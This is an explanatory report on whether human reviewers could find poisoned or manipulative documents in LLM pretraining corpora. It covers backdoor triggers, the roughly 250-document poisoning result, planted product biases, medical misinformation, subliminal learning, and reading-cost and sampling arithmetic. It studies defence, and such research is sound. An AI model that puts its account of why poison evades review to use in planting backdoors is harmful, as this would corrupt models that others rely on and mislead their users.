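# Can human review detect poisoned or manipulative documents in pretraining corpora?

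## What poisoned documents are and how a pretraining corpus is assembled

Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of material in a machine-learning system's training data so that the system behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are exposed to this risk from the first stage of their training, called pretraining. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection called the pretraining corpus. Most of this text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish.

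Developers measure a corpus in documents and tokens. A document is usually the text of one web page. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word. Current corpora run to trillions of tokens. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report on the language model of that name, gives a total of 20.7 trillion. To keep the arithmetic simple, this report uses an example corpus of 10 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, in which someone has planted 250 of the documents.

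In human review, people read the text or check where it came from, then decide whether a model should train on it. Their chance of finding those 250 documents depends on where they look as the corpus is assembled, what the planted text looks like, and how rare it is.

### From web page to training text

A hobbyist's page about repairing inkjet printers, with readers' comments at the bottom, can enter a corpus only if it is fetched by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web and gives its copies away. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the month's crawl took just over two weeks and holds 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains. The August archive is slightly larger, at 2.14 billion pages. Paris (2026), in *Measuring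 What the Crawler Sees*, lists nine well-known open corpora that draw on these archives and points out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

A person could already review the data at this point, and could do so by domain instead of by page. The June crawl has about 60 pages per domain, so the list of domains is far shorter, but at 33.6 million names it is still too long for anyone to read through.

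Next, software extracts plain text from the page's code, removing menus and layout. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated this step in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* and found that the extracted text usually includes readers' comments but not advertisements from automated ad networks. The printer page therefore keeps its comments, and the site's owner may know nothing about the people who wrote them. From here on, anyone who reviews the corpus reads the text without the design and pictures that help a visitor judge a website.

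Developers then filter the documents with rules. The standard rules limit a document's length, repetition and share of symbols, and *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) traces them to Gopher, an early language model from DeepMind. Other rules drop every page whose address is on a blocklist. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers began with 104 Common Crawl archives from 2013 to 2024. Their rule-based steps removed 76% of the pool, and a language classifier that kept only documents it rated more than 65% likely to be English removed another 2.5%.

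Quality classifiers, which are small models that score each document, remove more text. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports on a training run that outsiders can audit in full. Its developers took a public dataset whose creators had scored pages for educational value and kept the pages that scored at least 3, about a quarter of the dataset. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* also has a safety classifier for content that its developers' policies prohibit. All these filters check whether text is well formed, in the right language, useful or permitted, not whether someone planted it, and some planted text gets through, as Graf and colleagues estimated for comments. A person could read a sample of what each filter kept and another of what it dropped.

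Developers may also eventually stop using quality filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that models with at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better when trained on unfiltered web text than on the output of any of five filters, once they had trained for long enough. The pools of text were small, at most 10 billion tokens. If the result holds at full scale, developers will have a reason to drop those filters, which would also remove whatever protection they happen to give against poisoned documents.

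Many pipelines then remove duplicates, though the order of steps varies. Software breaks documents into short overlapping sequences of words, compares them, and discards near-copies. If ten other sites have reposted the printer page, this step removes most of the copies.

In the last step, mixing, developers combine web text with code, scientific papers and other sources in chosen proportions. The *OPEN-1B* mix holds about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. Its developers joined the documents end to end and cut the result into windows of 4,096 tokens, so the printer page might share a window with a tax guide and half a short story. A reviewer who opens the data at this stage sees stretches of text instead of pages, and can go back to the original website only if someone kept the addresses.

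*FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of pipelines for Common Crawl data as largely the same across developers. Developers also often reuse data that others have already processed. The *OPEN-1B* team added three light filters to datasets that other groups had cleaned, and the *EngGPT2* (2026) team relied on the original dataset creators' filtering and duplicate removal. If anyone ever looked at the printer page, it may well have been someone at another organisation, years earlier, checking for something else.

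### What a reader would see

A poisoned document is one that someone plants to make a model trained on it behave the way they want. A manipulative document is one that someone writes, for human readers or for models, to shift beliefs or preferences through false, slanted or covertly persuasive content. A page can be both, as observers have suspected of pages on the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites. Reviewers can see only the text, not the intent behind it, and planted text takes several forms.

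Poisoned documents are usually meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Some of these documents look broken. In the best-known experiment, each one opened with normal prose, continued with the trigger phrase and ended in a long run of random words and characters from many languages. Anyone who opened one would notice that something was wrong, but they might not conclude that it was deliberate, because failed text extraction and faulty web pages also produce garbage. Not every backdoor depends on visibly odd text. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning (later training on a smaller dataset), used some poisoned examples in which a reader would find nothing wrong.

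Other planted text reads like an ordinary opinion. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, wrote documents in which an assistant always preferred one product to another, for instance HP printers to Epson printers. They covered 50 pairs of products, and another 50 pairs of facts on which the assistant always gave the wrong answer. The documents had no trigger, so the bias could reach any user who asked about the subject. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between companies such as Boeing and Airbus. A comment under the printer page that recommends HP could be planted, or a customer could have written it in good faith, and a reviewer may not be able to tell which from the words alone.

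False factual content is harder still to detect for a reader who lacks the relevant knowledge. Alber and colleagues studied medical misinformation in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. As the technology news site TechSpot describes the experiment, they used the language model GPT-3.5 to write false medical text, which replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of three topics in copies of The Pile, an open corpus. When they lowered the share of misinformation to 0.001% of all training data, more than 7% of the trained model's answers still contained incorrect information. Models trained on clean data also make medical mistakes, so that figure should be compared with their error rate. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that the risk of medical harm was significantly greater at that level and that the common open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the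 poisoned ones.

### How much poison a model needs

Early experiments measured poison as a share of the data. Zhang and colleagues trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poison. They then put the models through post-training, which turns a raw model into a chat assistant. Three of the four planted behaviours still had a measurable effect afterwards: answering with gibberish after a trigger, repeating a confidential prompt after a trigger, and making biased comparisons. The fourth, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not. The gibberish behaviour persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poison.

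Zhang and colleagues also called manual verification of individual documents "virtually impossible" because of the size of the datasets. But if poisoning is measured as a share of the corpus, as they measure it, a larger corpus also makes an attacker's job harder. A share of 0.001% of the example corpus is 100,000 documents, which is a lot of text to place on the web.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents in the corpus. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computing power well, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion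 to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor again made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team had the models continue 300 passages of clean text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is high when each next token is hard to predict, as it is in random text. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the output was already visibly degraded. The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training.

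Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model, at its standard amount of data, and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor still worked even though the share was more than 20 times smaller. Results varied more between model sizes with 250 documents than with 500. Anthropic, which makes Claude and was a partner in the study, published charts with its own account of the work. They show the smallest model ending with a rise of about 240 and the others with roughly 400 to 500.

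Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution by clean text. Model size cannot fully explain the result, though, because in the runs with half and double the data, models of the same size acquired the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents. In a separate experiment, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The researchers guess that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text, however much clean text lies between them. Further training on only clean data, however, slowly weakened the German backdoor.

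At a share of 0.001%, the example corpus would contain 100,000 poisoned documents to find, whereas the fixed count is 250.

The fixed count has been shown only for corpora much smaller than the example corpus. At 10 trillion tokens, the example is nearly 40 times as large as the largest corpus Souly and colleagues studied. They did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Anthropic likewise calls it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. A later result suggests that more harmful behaviours do need more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour and tested it after post-training. Using 250 documents gave 0% success in every run, on models of up to 4 billion parameters, though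 larger numbers of documents sometimes worked.

An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general also has to consider what share of its training data to poison. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured Δ, the relative rise in a model's perplexity on clean text, against ε, the poisoned share of its training data. Their results fit the curve Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where C and a depend on model size and training length. A tiny share therefore does little general damage, even if it is enough to plant one narrow behaviour.

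Studies of planted opinions and false facts also measure the poison as a share of the training data. Graf and colleagues tested planted preferences at 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of tokens, on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and found a clear shift. After further training on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. The figure of 250 documents comes from work on a simple backdoor made of conspicuous text, and none of this evidence shows that so few documents could change which printer a large model recommends. Planting plausible opinions may take many more documents, which would give reviewers more chances to see one, but each would be much harder to recognise.

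### Four measures of detection

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 documents, 10 of them poisoned, and flags the ones that look suspicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all documents that are poisoned, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of poisoned documents that the reviewer flags, 8 in 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of clean documents that the reviewer flags, 99 in 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, 8 in 107, or about 7.5%. The same four measures apply to an automated filter, which is a rule, classifier or language model that keeps or drops documents without a person reading them.

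Precision follows from the other three:

precision = (prevalence × detection rate) ÷ (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate)

The share of flagged documents that are actually poisoned can fall sharply even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. In the example corpus, 250 of the 10 billion documents are poisoned, or one in 40 million. A reviewer with the rates in the table who read the whole corpus would flag 200 poisoned documents and about a billion clean ones.

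### Five forms of human review

Anthropic points out that people defending a corpus have one advantage, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first and the defenders can then inspect both the data and the finished model. They can do this in five ways.

- Reading everything. People read each document before the model trains on it.
- Reading a random sample. People draw documents by chance and judge the rest of the corpus from what they find.
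- Reading what filters flag. Automated filters pick out a small number of suspicious documents and people read only those, an arrangement known as triage. Poison that the filters pass never reaches a reader.
- Vetting sources. People judge websites, contributors and dataset publishers instead of individual texts. For this they need provenance, a verifiable record of where a document came from, when someone collected it and whether it has changed since.
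- Investigating after a model misbehaves. People start from a strange output and search the corpus for the documents behind it. Somebody has to see the strange output first, and a backdoor stays silent without its trigger. When Zhang and colleagues left the trigger out, they could not tell the output of their gibberish-backdoored models from that of clean ones by its perplexity.

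## How much text people could read, and how often they would meet the poison

Suppose reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read and never flag a clean one. Real reviewers make mistakes, but under this assumption the only limit on human review is how much people can read.

### The size of current corpora

FineWeb is a public collection of English web text from the AI company Hugging Face. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that it had 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl archives at release. It has since grown, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) puts it at more than 18.5 trillion. FineWeb-2, a sister collection for other languages, has about 3 trillion tokens in 5 billion documents, according to *EngGPT2*. It covers more than 1,000 languages, so no single team could read all of it.

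*Olmo 3* reports document counts for each stage of the model's corpus, Dolma 3. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering reduced these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Adding scientific papers, code and other sources brought the pool to 9.97 billion documents and 9.31 trillion tokens, an average of about 930 tokens per document. The developers then drew a training mix of 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens from this pool, repeating some of the better text.

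The example corpus has 10 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 trillion tokens in total. That is close to the size of the Dolma 3 pool and about half the size of FineWeb or of the 20.7 trillion tokens used to train JoyAI-LLM Flash. Companies with the leading commercial models rarely disclose how much text they train on.

These counts also show that reviewers should wait until the filtering software has finished. The Dolma 3 developers had 26 times as many web documents before filtering as after, and most of the documents removed were copies, spam or text in the wrong language.

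### Reading every document

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, one document of 750 words takes a little over three minutes. The whole example corpus contains 7.5 trillion words:

7.5 trillion words ÷ 238 words a minute ÷ 60 minutes ≈ 525 million hours

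If a full-time reader spends all 1,800 working hours in a year reading, that is about 290,000 person-years. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, which gives a range of roughly 230,000 to 400,000 person-years. At its current size, FineWeb would take about 540,000 person-years to read at the average speed.

One full-time reader would read about 34,000 documents a year. If one document in every 40 million is poisoned, this reader would meet a poisoned one about every 1,170 years.

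Reviewers may be able to skip repeated text. FineWeb's creators removed duplicates within each archive but not between archives, so a page that the crawler saved in several months can appear several times. The *FineWeb Datasheet* describes a test that kept only one copy per web address, which removed 71.5% of a 20-trillion-token version and left 5.6 trillion tokens, or about 160,000 person-years of reading. But a page can change between crawls, so approving one version does not show that the others are safe.

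Training people to read faster would not help much. The eyes take in text during brief pauses, about four a second, and see only seven or eight letters clearly in each. Brysbaert reports a calculation that puts the resulting limit at around 280 words a minute. He also cites a review of speed reading by Rayner and colleagues, which concluded that people cannot exceed 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Scanning a text for particular words is faster than reading it, at 650 words a minute by an older estimate. Scanning the example corpus at that speed would still take 107,000 person-years, and it would work only for some kinds of poison, since a reviewer would notice a run of random characters but not a wrong drug dose in a well-written paragraph.

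Content moderators already work much faster than this. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that moderators in India were routinely given about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift. At that pace, reviewers would finish the example corpus in about 30,000 person-years. But they would have only 19 seconds per document, enough to read 76 of its 750 words. Reading the whole document in that time would require more than 2,300 words a minute. At a normal reading speed, reviewers would miss any poison that appears only in the nine tenths of the text they skip.

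### Money and time

At an assumed $15 an hour, including everything the employer pays, reading the whole example corpus would cost $7.9 billion. Every extra dollar per hour would add $525 million. Hiring in countries with lower wages would reduce the cost, but people who learned English as a second language read it more slowly, which would cancel part of the saving. At the moderators' pace, the work would cost $800 million.

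A small developer could not afford either sum. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, trained at 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU, the type of chip developers use for training. At that speed, one pass through the example corpus would take about 1.4 million GPU-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, so the training run would cost $2 million to $4 million. Paying people to read the same text would cost roughly 1,900 to 3,700 times as much. It would also cost far more than some commercial developers spend on computing for all their research. Denain and Wu put that annual spending at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, two Chinese companies.

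The largest companies have much more to spend. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing power for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of models it released. The research group Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to the company's prospectus, as described in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third-quarter figure at nearly $10 billion, including infrastructure.

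These totals include running models for customers, so they overstate spending on training. Still, a company that spends $10 billion on computing in three months could pay $7.9 billion to have its corpus read if it thought the result was worth the money. That would be many times the cost of the training run itself. The most expensive single run in Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, which Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*, cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

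Time does not rule the project out either, because readers can work in parallel. The job would take 290,000 people a year, or nearly 1.2 million people three months. Developers reuse corpora, so one reading could serve several models, and after that only new text would need to be read. If about 4% of the pages in the June 2026 Common Crawl archive remained after filtering and duplicate removal, as in Dolma 3, that month would add about 80 million documents. Keeping up would take about 28,000 full-time readers and cost $64 million a month.

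A few very rich companies would therefore have enough money and time to have people read the whole corpus, but it would be a very poor use of both. If the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents, the developer would pay more than $31 million for each one it removed, even if its reviewers never made a mistake.

### Reading a random sample

A cheaper approach is to read some documents, chosen at random, and treat them as evidence about the rest. Let N be the number of documents in the corpus, k the number of poisoned ones and n the number that reviewers draw. A single draw misses the poison with probability 1 − k/N. All n draws miss it with probability (1 − k/N)^n, so the chance of meeting at least one poisoned document is:

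1 − (1 − k/N)^n

The formula is exact only when reviewers can draw the same document twice, but it is almost exact otherwise if the sample is a small part of the corpus. In the example corpus, k/N is one in 40 million.

| Documents read | Chance of meeting at least one poisoned document | Person-years | Cost at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.025% | 0.3 | $7,900 |
| 1 million | 2.5% | 29 | $790,000 |
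| 27.7 million | 50% | 810 | $22 million |
| 120 million | 95% | 3,500 | $94 million |

A team of 29 people could read for a year and still have 39 chances in 40 of seeing no poison at all.

They would learn very little from such a result. If n randomly chosen documents are all clean, the prevalence of poisoned documents could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to 5%. After a million clean documents, the true prevalence could still be three in a million, or 30,000 poisoned documents in the example corpus. That is 120 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor.

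Sampling works far better against an attacker who needs a fixed share of the corpus. If 0.001% of the documents were poisoned, reviewers would have an even chance of finding one after reading about 69,000 documents, which would take two person-years. At 0.1%, they would need to read only about 700, which would take less than a week. But a simple backdoor was found to need a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, which makes sampling less effective as the corpus grows. If that number stays at 250 while the corpus doubles, reviewers have to double their sample to keep the same chance of finding one.

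Large companies could afford enough review for an even chance of finding one poisoned document. It would cost $22 million, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. However, the find would only warn the company of the poisoning, since the other 249 documents would still be in the corpus. To cut the number to 100, which was too few to implant the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, reviewers would have to read a random 60% of the corpus, which would take about 175,000 person-years.

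### When poisoned documents have something in common

Finding one poisoned document helps much more if it leads to the others. If all 250 documents came from one website, a reviewer who recognised one could look up everything else from that site. If they shared an unusual phrase, a text search would find the rest. A shared topic would help less, because thousands of harmless pages may discuss the same printer or medicine.

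Clustering affects the chance of that first find if reviewers draw entire websites, but not if they draw single documents from the whole corpus. Suppose the example corpus consists of 40 million sites with 250 documents each, and one site holds all the poison. Reviewers who read 4,000 complete sites would read a million documents, but their chance of including the poisoned site would be only one in 10,000, compared with one in 40 for finding poison in a million separately drawn documents. If they did include that site, they would find all 250 poisoned documents at once, so the average number of finds is the same under both plans.

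Sorting the corpus into groups would greatly reduce the reading, but only if reviewers had a reason to suspect one group. The *Olmo 3* developers sorted their web documents into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 levels of quality, giving 480 groups. If the groups in the example corpus were equal in size, each would have about 21 million documents. If all the poison were in one group and reviewers knew which, they would have an even chance of encountering some after reading about 58,000 documents from that group, which would take less than two person-years. If they didn't know which group it was in, they would have to read that many documents in all 480 groups, for a total of 27.7 million, the same as without sorting.

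Repeated wording is a useful clue, but it tends to be hard to see in a sample. The *FineWeb Datasheet* simulates a collection of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appears 100 times. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document looks unique. Noticeable numbers of pairs appear at 100 billion tokens, but most documents in the sample don't have visible copies until it reaches 1 trillion tokens, or 5% of the collection.

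The same would happen with poison. If the 250 documents were identical, reviewers who read a million documents would have about a 0.03% chance of coming across two of them and noticing the match. Software that compares every document with every other can find such copies without relying on chance. In Dolma 3, such software identified 67% of the filtered web documents as exact duplicates.

### What small samples can measure

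Random samples are much better at measuring common faults, because the accuracy of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and very little on the size of the corpus. Graf and colleagues used software to check 181,857 pages from one Common Crawl archive and detected comments on 3.4% of them. If the pages were independent draws, the margin of error would be less than 0.1 percentage points, even though the archive holds billions of pages.

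People can do this kind of work too. One person could read 1,000 documents in about 53 hours and estimate the rate of a fault that affects 3.4% of the corpus to within about 1.1 percentage points. That is accurate enough to show that a problem is common, such as extraction software leaving menus in the text or mixing up columns. Developers can then correct the software, which repairs every affected document, including the billions that nobody read.

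The same 1,000 documents would be of little use for anything rare. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so about half of all samples that size would contain no Wikipedia articles. The poisoned documents in the example corpus are about 27,000 times rarer than Wikipedia articles are in Dolma 3.

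## Experiments in which people inspected training data for planted samples

Reviewers miss some of the poisoned documents they read and flag some clean ones. A few research teams have measured these errors by planting samples in training data and asking people to find them. One of the tests described here used photographs and the others used short texts, so none used web pages from a pretraining corpus. They are still the most direct evidence of what people notice when they know that someone has planted samples.

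### Photographs and their labels

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test, with 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, each with a label such as "truck" or "frog". Image-recognition software trains on both the picture and its label, so an attacker can alter either or both. The team prepared a set of 1,000 images for each of 16 attacks, with 100 poisoned images in each set. A different group of three people inspected each set and judged whether each image was clean and consistent with its label.

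The reviewers flagged 9.13% of the clean images by mistake. How many poisoned images they found depended mostly on whether the label was wrong.

| What the attacker altered | Sets | Poisoned images missed | Poisoned share of the images that reviewers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Label and picture | 10 | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Picture only | 5 | more than 86% | about 9.5% |

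The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming the same false alarm rate for every attack. Before inspection, 10% of the images in each set were poisoned. Inspection cut this to about 1% when the labels were wrong, but hardly changed it when the labels were right. Someone who flagged 100 images at random would miss about 90 of the 100 poisoned ones, so the professionals did little better than chance on altered pictures with correct labels. Most of the automated methods that Zeng and colleagues tried did better than people on those pictures, but people did much better than the software of the time on images with wrong labels.

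Automated defences can fail even when only 1% of the images that pass human review are poisoned. The study tested whether people could pick out a small clean set of images for such defences to use as a reference. One detector normally caught 99.95% of poisoned images, but it caught only 3.11% when one of the 100 images in its reference set was poisoned. Another defence, which tries to remove the backdoor from a finished model, reduced the backdoor's success rate to 13% with a clean reference set. When 8 of 1,000 reference images were poisoned, the backdoor still worked 82% of the time. The images that the reviewers passed would therefore have been too contaminated for either defence, even in the category where people did best.

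The reviewers also threw away a lot of good data. If the overall false alarm rate applies to the set where only labels were wrong, about 47% of the images they flagged in that set were clean.

The high detection rate for wrong labels is weak evidence about pretraining corpora, because a web page has no label to contradict its content. A reviewer needs some other inconsistency, such as prose that turns into random characters or a statement the reviewer knows is false. Without one, the task is closer to finding altered pictures that have correct labels. The comparison isn't exact, since a change to a picture can be too faint to see, while every word of a planted text is visible.

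### Sentences from film reviews

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) reports an experiment in which seven students looked for planted text in a dataset of sentences from film reviews, which developers use to train software to tell praise from criticism. The students were all native English speakers, were paid $18 an hour, and had no other part in the project.

The students saw 200 clean sentences and 200 planted ones, 20 from each of ten attacks. Each page showed ten planted and ten clean sentences in random order, and the students picked the ones that stood out. They had already done two other tasks with similar sentences, partly to learn what planted text looks like, and a practice round with explanations. The researchers expected the search to take an hour and a half, or about 13 seconds per sentence.

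In nine of the ten attacks, the trigger changed the trained software's answer at least 72% of the time. The students missed between 22% and 76% of the planted sentences from these nine attacks, and the nine miss rates averaged 53%. The sentences they caught most often were ones that the planted words had made ungrammatical. They missed 94% of the sentences from the tenth attack, but that attack worked only 11% of the time.

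The students probably flagged few clean sentences, since they flagged only 6% of the sentences from the tenth attack, which read almost like ordinary ones. This suggests that they did not simply flag half of everything, which would also have produced a miss rate of about half. You and Lowd show the result for clean sentences as a line on a chart but don't print the number, so readers cannot calculate an exact precision.

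In an earlier task, the students judged whether each sentence was positive or negative. The majority judgment matched the dataset's label for 93% of clean sentences, but for only 18% of sentences from one attack and 69% from another. Those two attacks had damaged the meaning of the text, so a reviewer who only checked labels would have caught many of the poisoned sentences.

Many studies of poisoned text use software instead of human reviewers to score how natural a sentence is or how close it stays to the original. You and Lowd compared six such measures with the students' judgements and found that the scores often contradicted what people noticed. For example, some ungrammatical sentences scored very well. Claims that poison is undetectable based on such scores therefore don't show that people would miss it.

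Results varied just as much in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), where 34 students tried to pick the one planted text out of five. Their success rate ranged from below the 20% expected by chance to 97%, depending on the attack.

Human detection rates in these experiments range from almost zero to more than 90%, mostly because the kinds of poison differed. A single rate for all poisoned data would be misleading, so any estimate for a corpus has to assume what the attacker planted.

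### How a real corpus differs

Planted samples were far more common in these tests than they would be on the web. They made up half of the sentences in You and Lowd, a fifth of the texts in Chen et al. and a tenth of the images in Zeng et al. In the example corpus, even a reviewer who matched the best result from the photographs would flag about four million clean documents for every poisoned one. That estimate is optimistic, because search experiments have found that people also become worse at noticing targets when they almost never see them.

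The participants also knew there was something to find. The students in You and Lowd's study had seen examples of planted sentences with explanations, and Chen and colleagues' students knew exactly one text in every five was planted. Someone who reviews web documents for quality has no such warning and is usually looking for other faults, such as leftover menus or text in the wrong language. Even a reviewer looking for poison doesn't know which form it will take. None of the three tests measured how often people notice planted text without a warning, and that rate could be much lower.

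A document's length could make planted text easier or harder to detect. A film-review sentence gives a reader very little evidence, whereas the gibberish documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged about 1,700 tokens. But a planted comment might be a single line below a long article about printers, and a reviewer with 19 seconds per document would probably never reach it.

The film reviews were also much more alike than web pages are. They were all about the same length, on the same subject and in similar language, so an odd one had a good chance of standing out. A web corpus is full of odd text that nobody planted, such as machine translations, product codes, song lyrics, forum jokes and pages mangled by extraction software. Flagging everything strange would produce a very large number of false alarms, and reviewers might get used to strange text and stop flagging it.

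These experiments were also small. You and Lowd used 20 sentences for each attack, so one unusually obvious sentence could change a miss rate by up to five percentage points. Zeng and colleagues had three reviewers for each attack. The participants were students and professional labellers. Specialists in poisoned data might do better, and doctors might be better at spotting false medical statements.

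The film reviews were fine-tuning data, which people can realistically read in full. At 13 seconds each, one person could check all 6,920 training sentences in about 25 hours. If the poisoned sentences amounted to 5% of that number, as in You and Lowd's main experiments, there would be about 350 of them, and a reader who missed 53% would leave more than 180 in place. With small datasets like this one, the main problem is that people read poisoned sentences without recognising them. Pretraining data would add a second problem, because reviewers would never reach most of it.

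### Data with nothing to find

Better readers would not help with some kinds of training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and argue that the effect is fragile. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it answers "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

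A reviewer who opened this dataset would see lines such as "412, 533, 654". *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also gave the data to language models, which could not identify the trait either.

The trait might still leave a clue that a clever reader could work out. A model with a preference for cats might write more nines, because people say that cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the weights (the adjustable numbers) of both teacher and student. If learned associations like the nine lives carried the trait, the noise should have obscured them and weakened the effect. If accidental connections inside the model carried it, the noise should have created more of them and strengthened the effect. The effect became stronger by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters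 and 1.3 in a Llama model with 8 billion. They accept that this does not prove noise is the only cause. If they are right about the accidental connections, more knowledge would not help a reviewer find the trait, because the numbers have no meaning to recognise.

Software might detect more than people can. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping the frequency of each number the same. Pythia students with 160 million parameters still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students with about a billion parameters acquired 5% to 36%. Part of the signal therefore lies in how often each number appears. In principle, a program could compare those frequencies with the output of an uninstructed copy of the teacher, which nobody could do by reading the lists, but the defender would need to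 know which model had written the text.

### Harmless items that act together

Other data is readable and each item is harmless by itself, but enough of it changes a model. Betley and colleagues reported examples in December 2025. In one, the training data consisted of requests for the name of a bird, and the answers were 208 names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use. After fine-tuning on them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took on a nineteenth-century persona in answers that had nothing to do with birds. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends this experiment. In another example, cited in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), training on facts about Hitler gave a model a Hitler persona.

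A reviewer who reads a single exchange, in which someone asks for a bird and gets the answer "Swallow-tailed Hawk", has no reason to flag it. Someone who knows birds and sees all 208 names together could well notice that every one is out of date. The number lists, by contrast, look as meaningless in bulk as they do individually. But a random sample of a large corpus almost never shows reviewers the bird examples side by side.

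Reviewers could also test a suspect batch by fine-tuning a small model on it and checking whether the model changes. Clarke and colleagues found that this check can miss a poisoned batch. Their batch contained 5,000 number lists from a teacher model instructed to answer in German, and all the requests shared a trigger. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists without the trigger, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never without it. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and even 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers.

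Their proposed explanation is that when every example contains both a number task and the trigger, the dataset doesn't separate the two, and the student tends to link German to the task. It then produces no German in ordinary conversation. On this account, if the dataset also has clean examples of the same task, the student learns that the task alone does not go with German and links German to the trigger instead.

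The same thing happened with the bird names. Trained on 600 examples of old names, an open model with 8 billion parameters showed the nineteenth-century persona in 8% of its answers to prompts that contained the trigger. Adding 20,000 examples with modern names raised the figure to 72%. A reviewer who tested only the suspicious part of a dataset would therefore leave out the harmless-looking examples that make it dangerous.

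### Whether such data would work in pretraining
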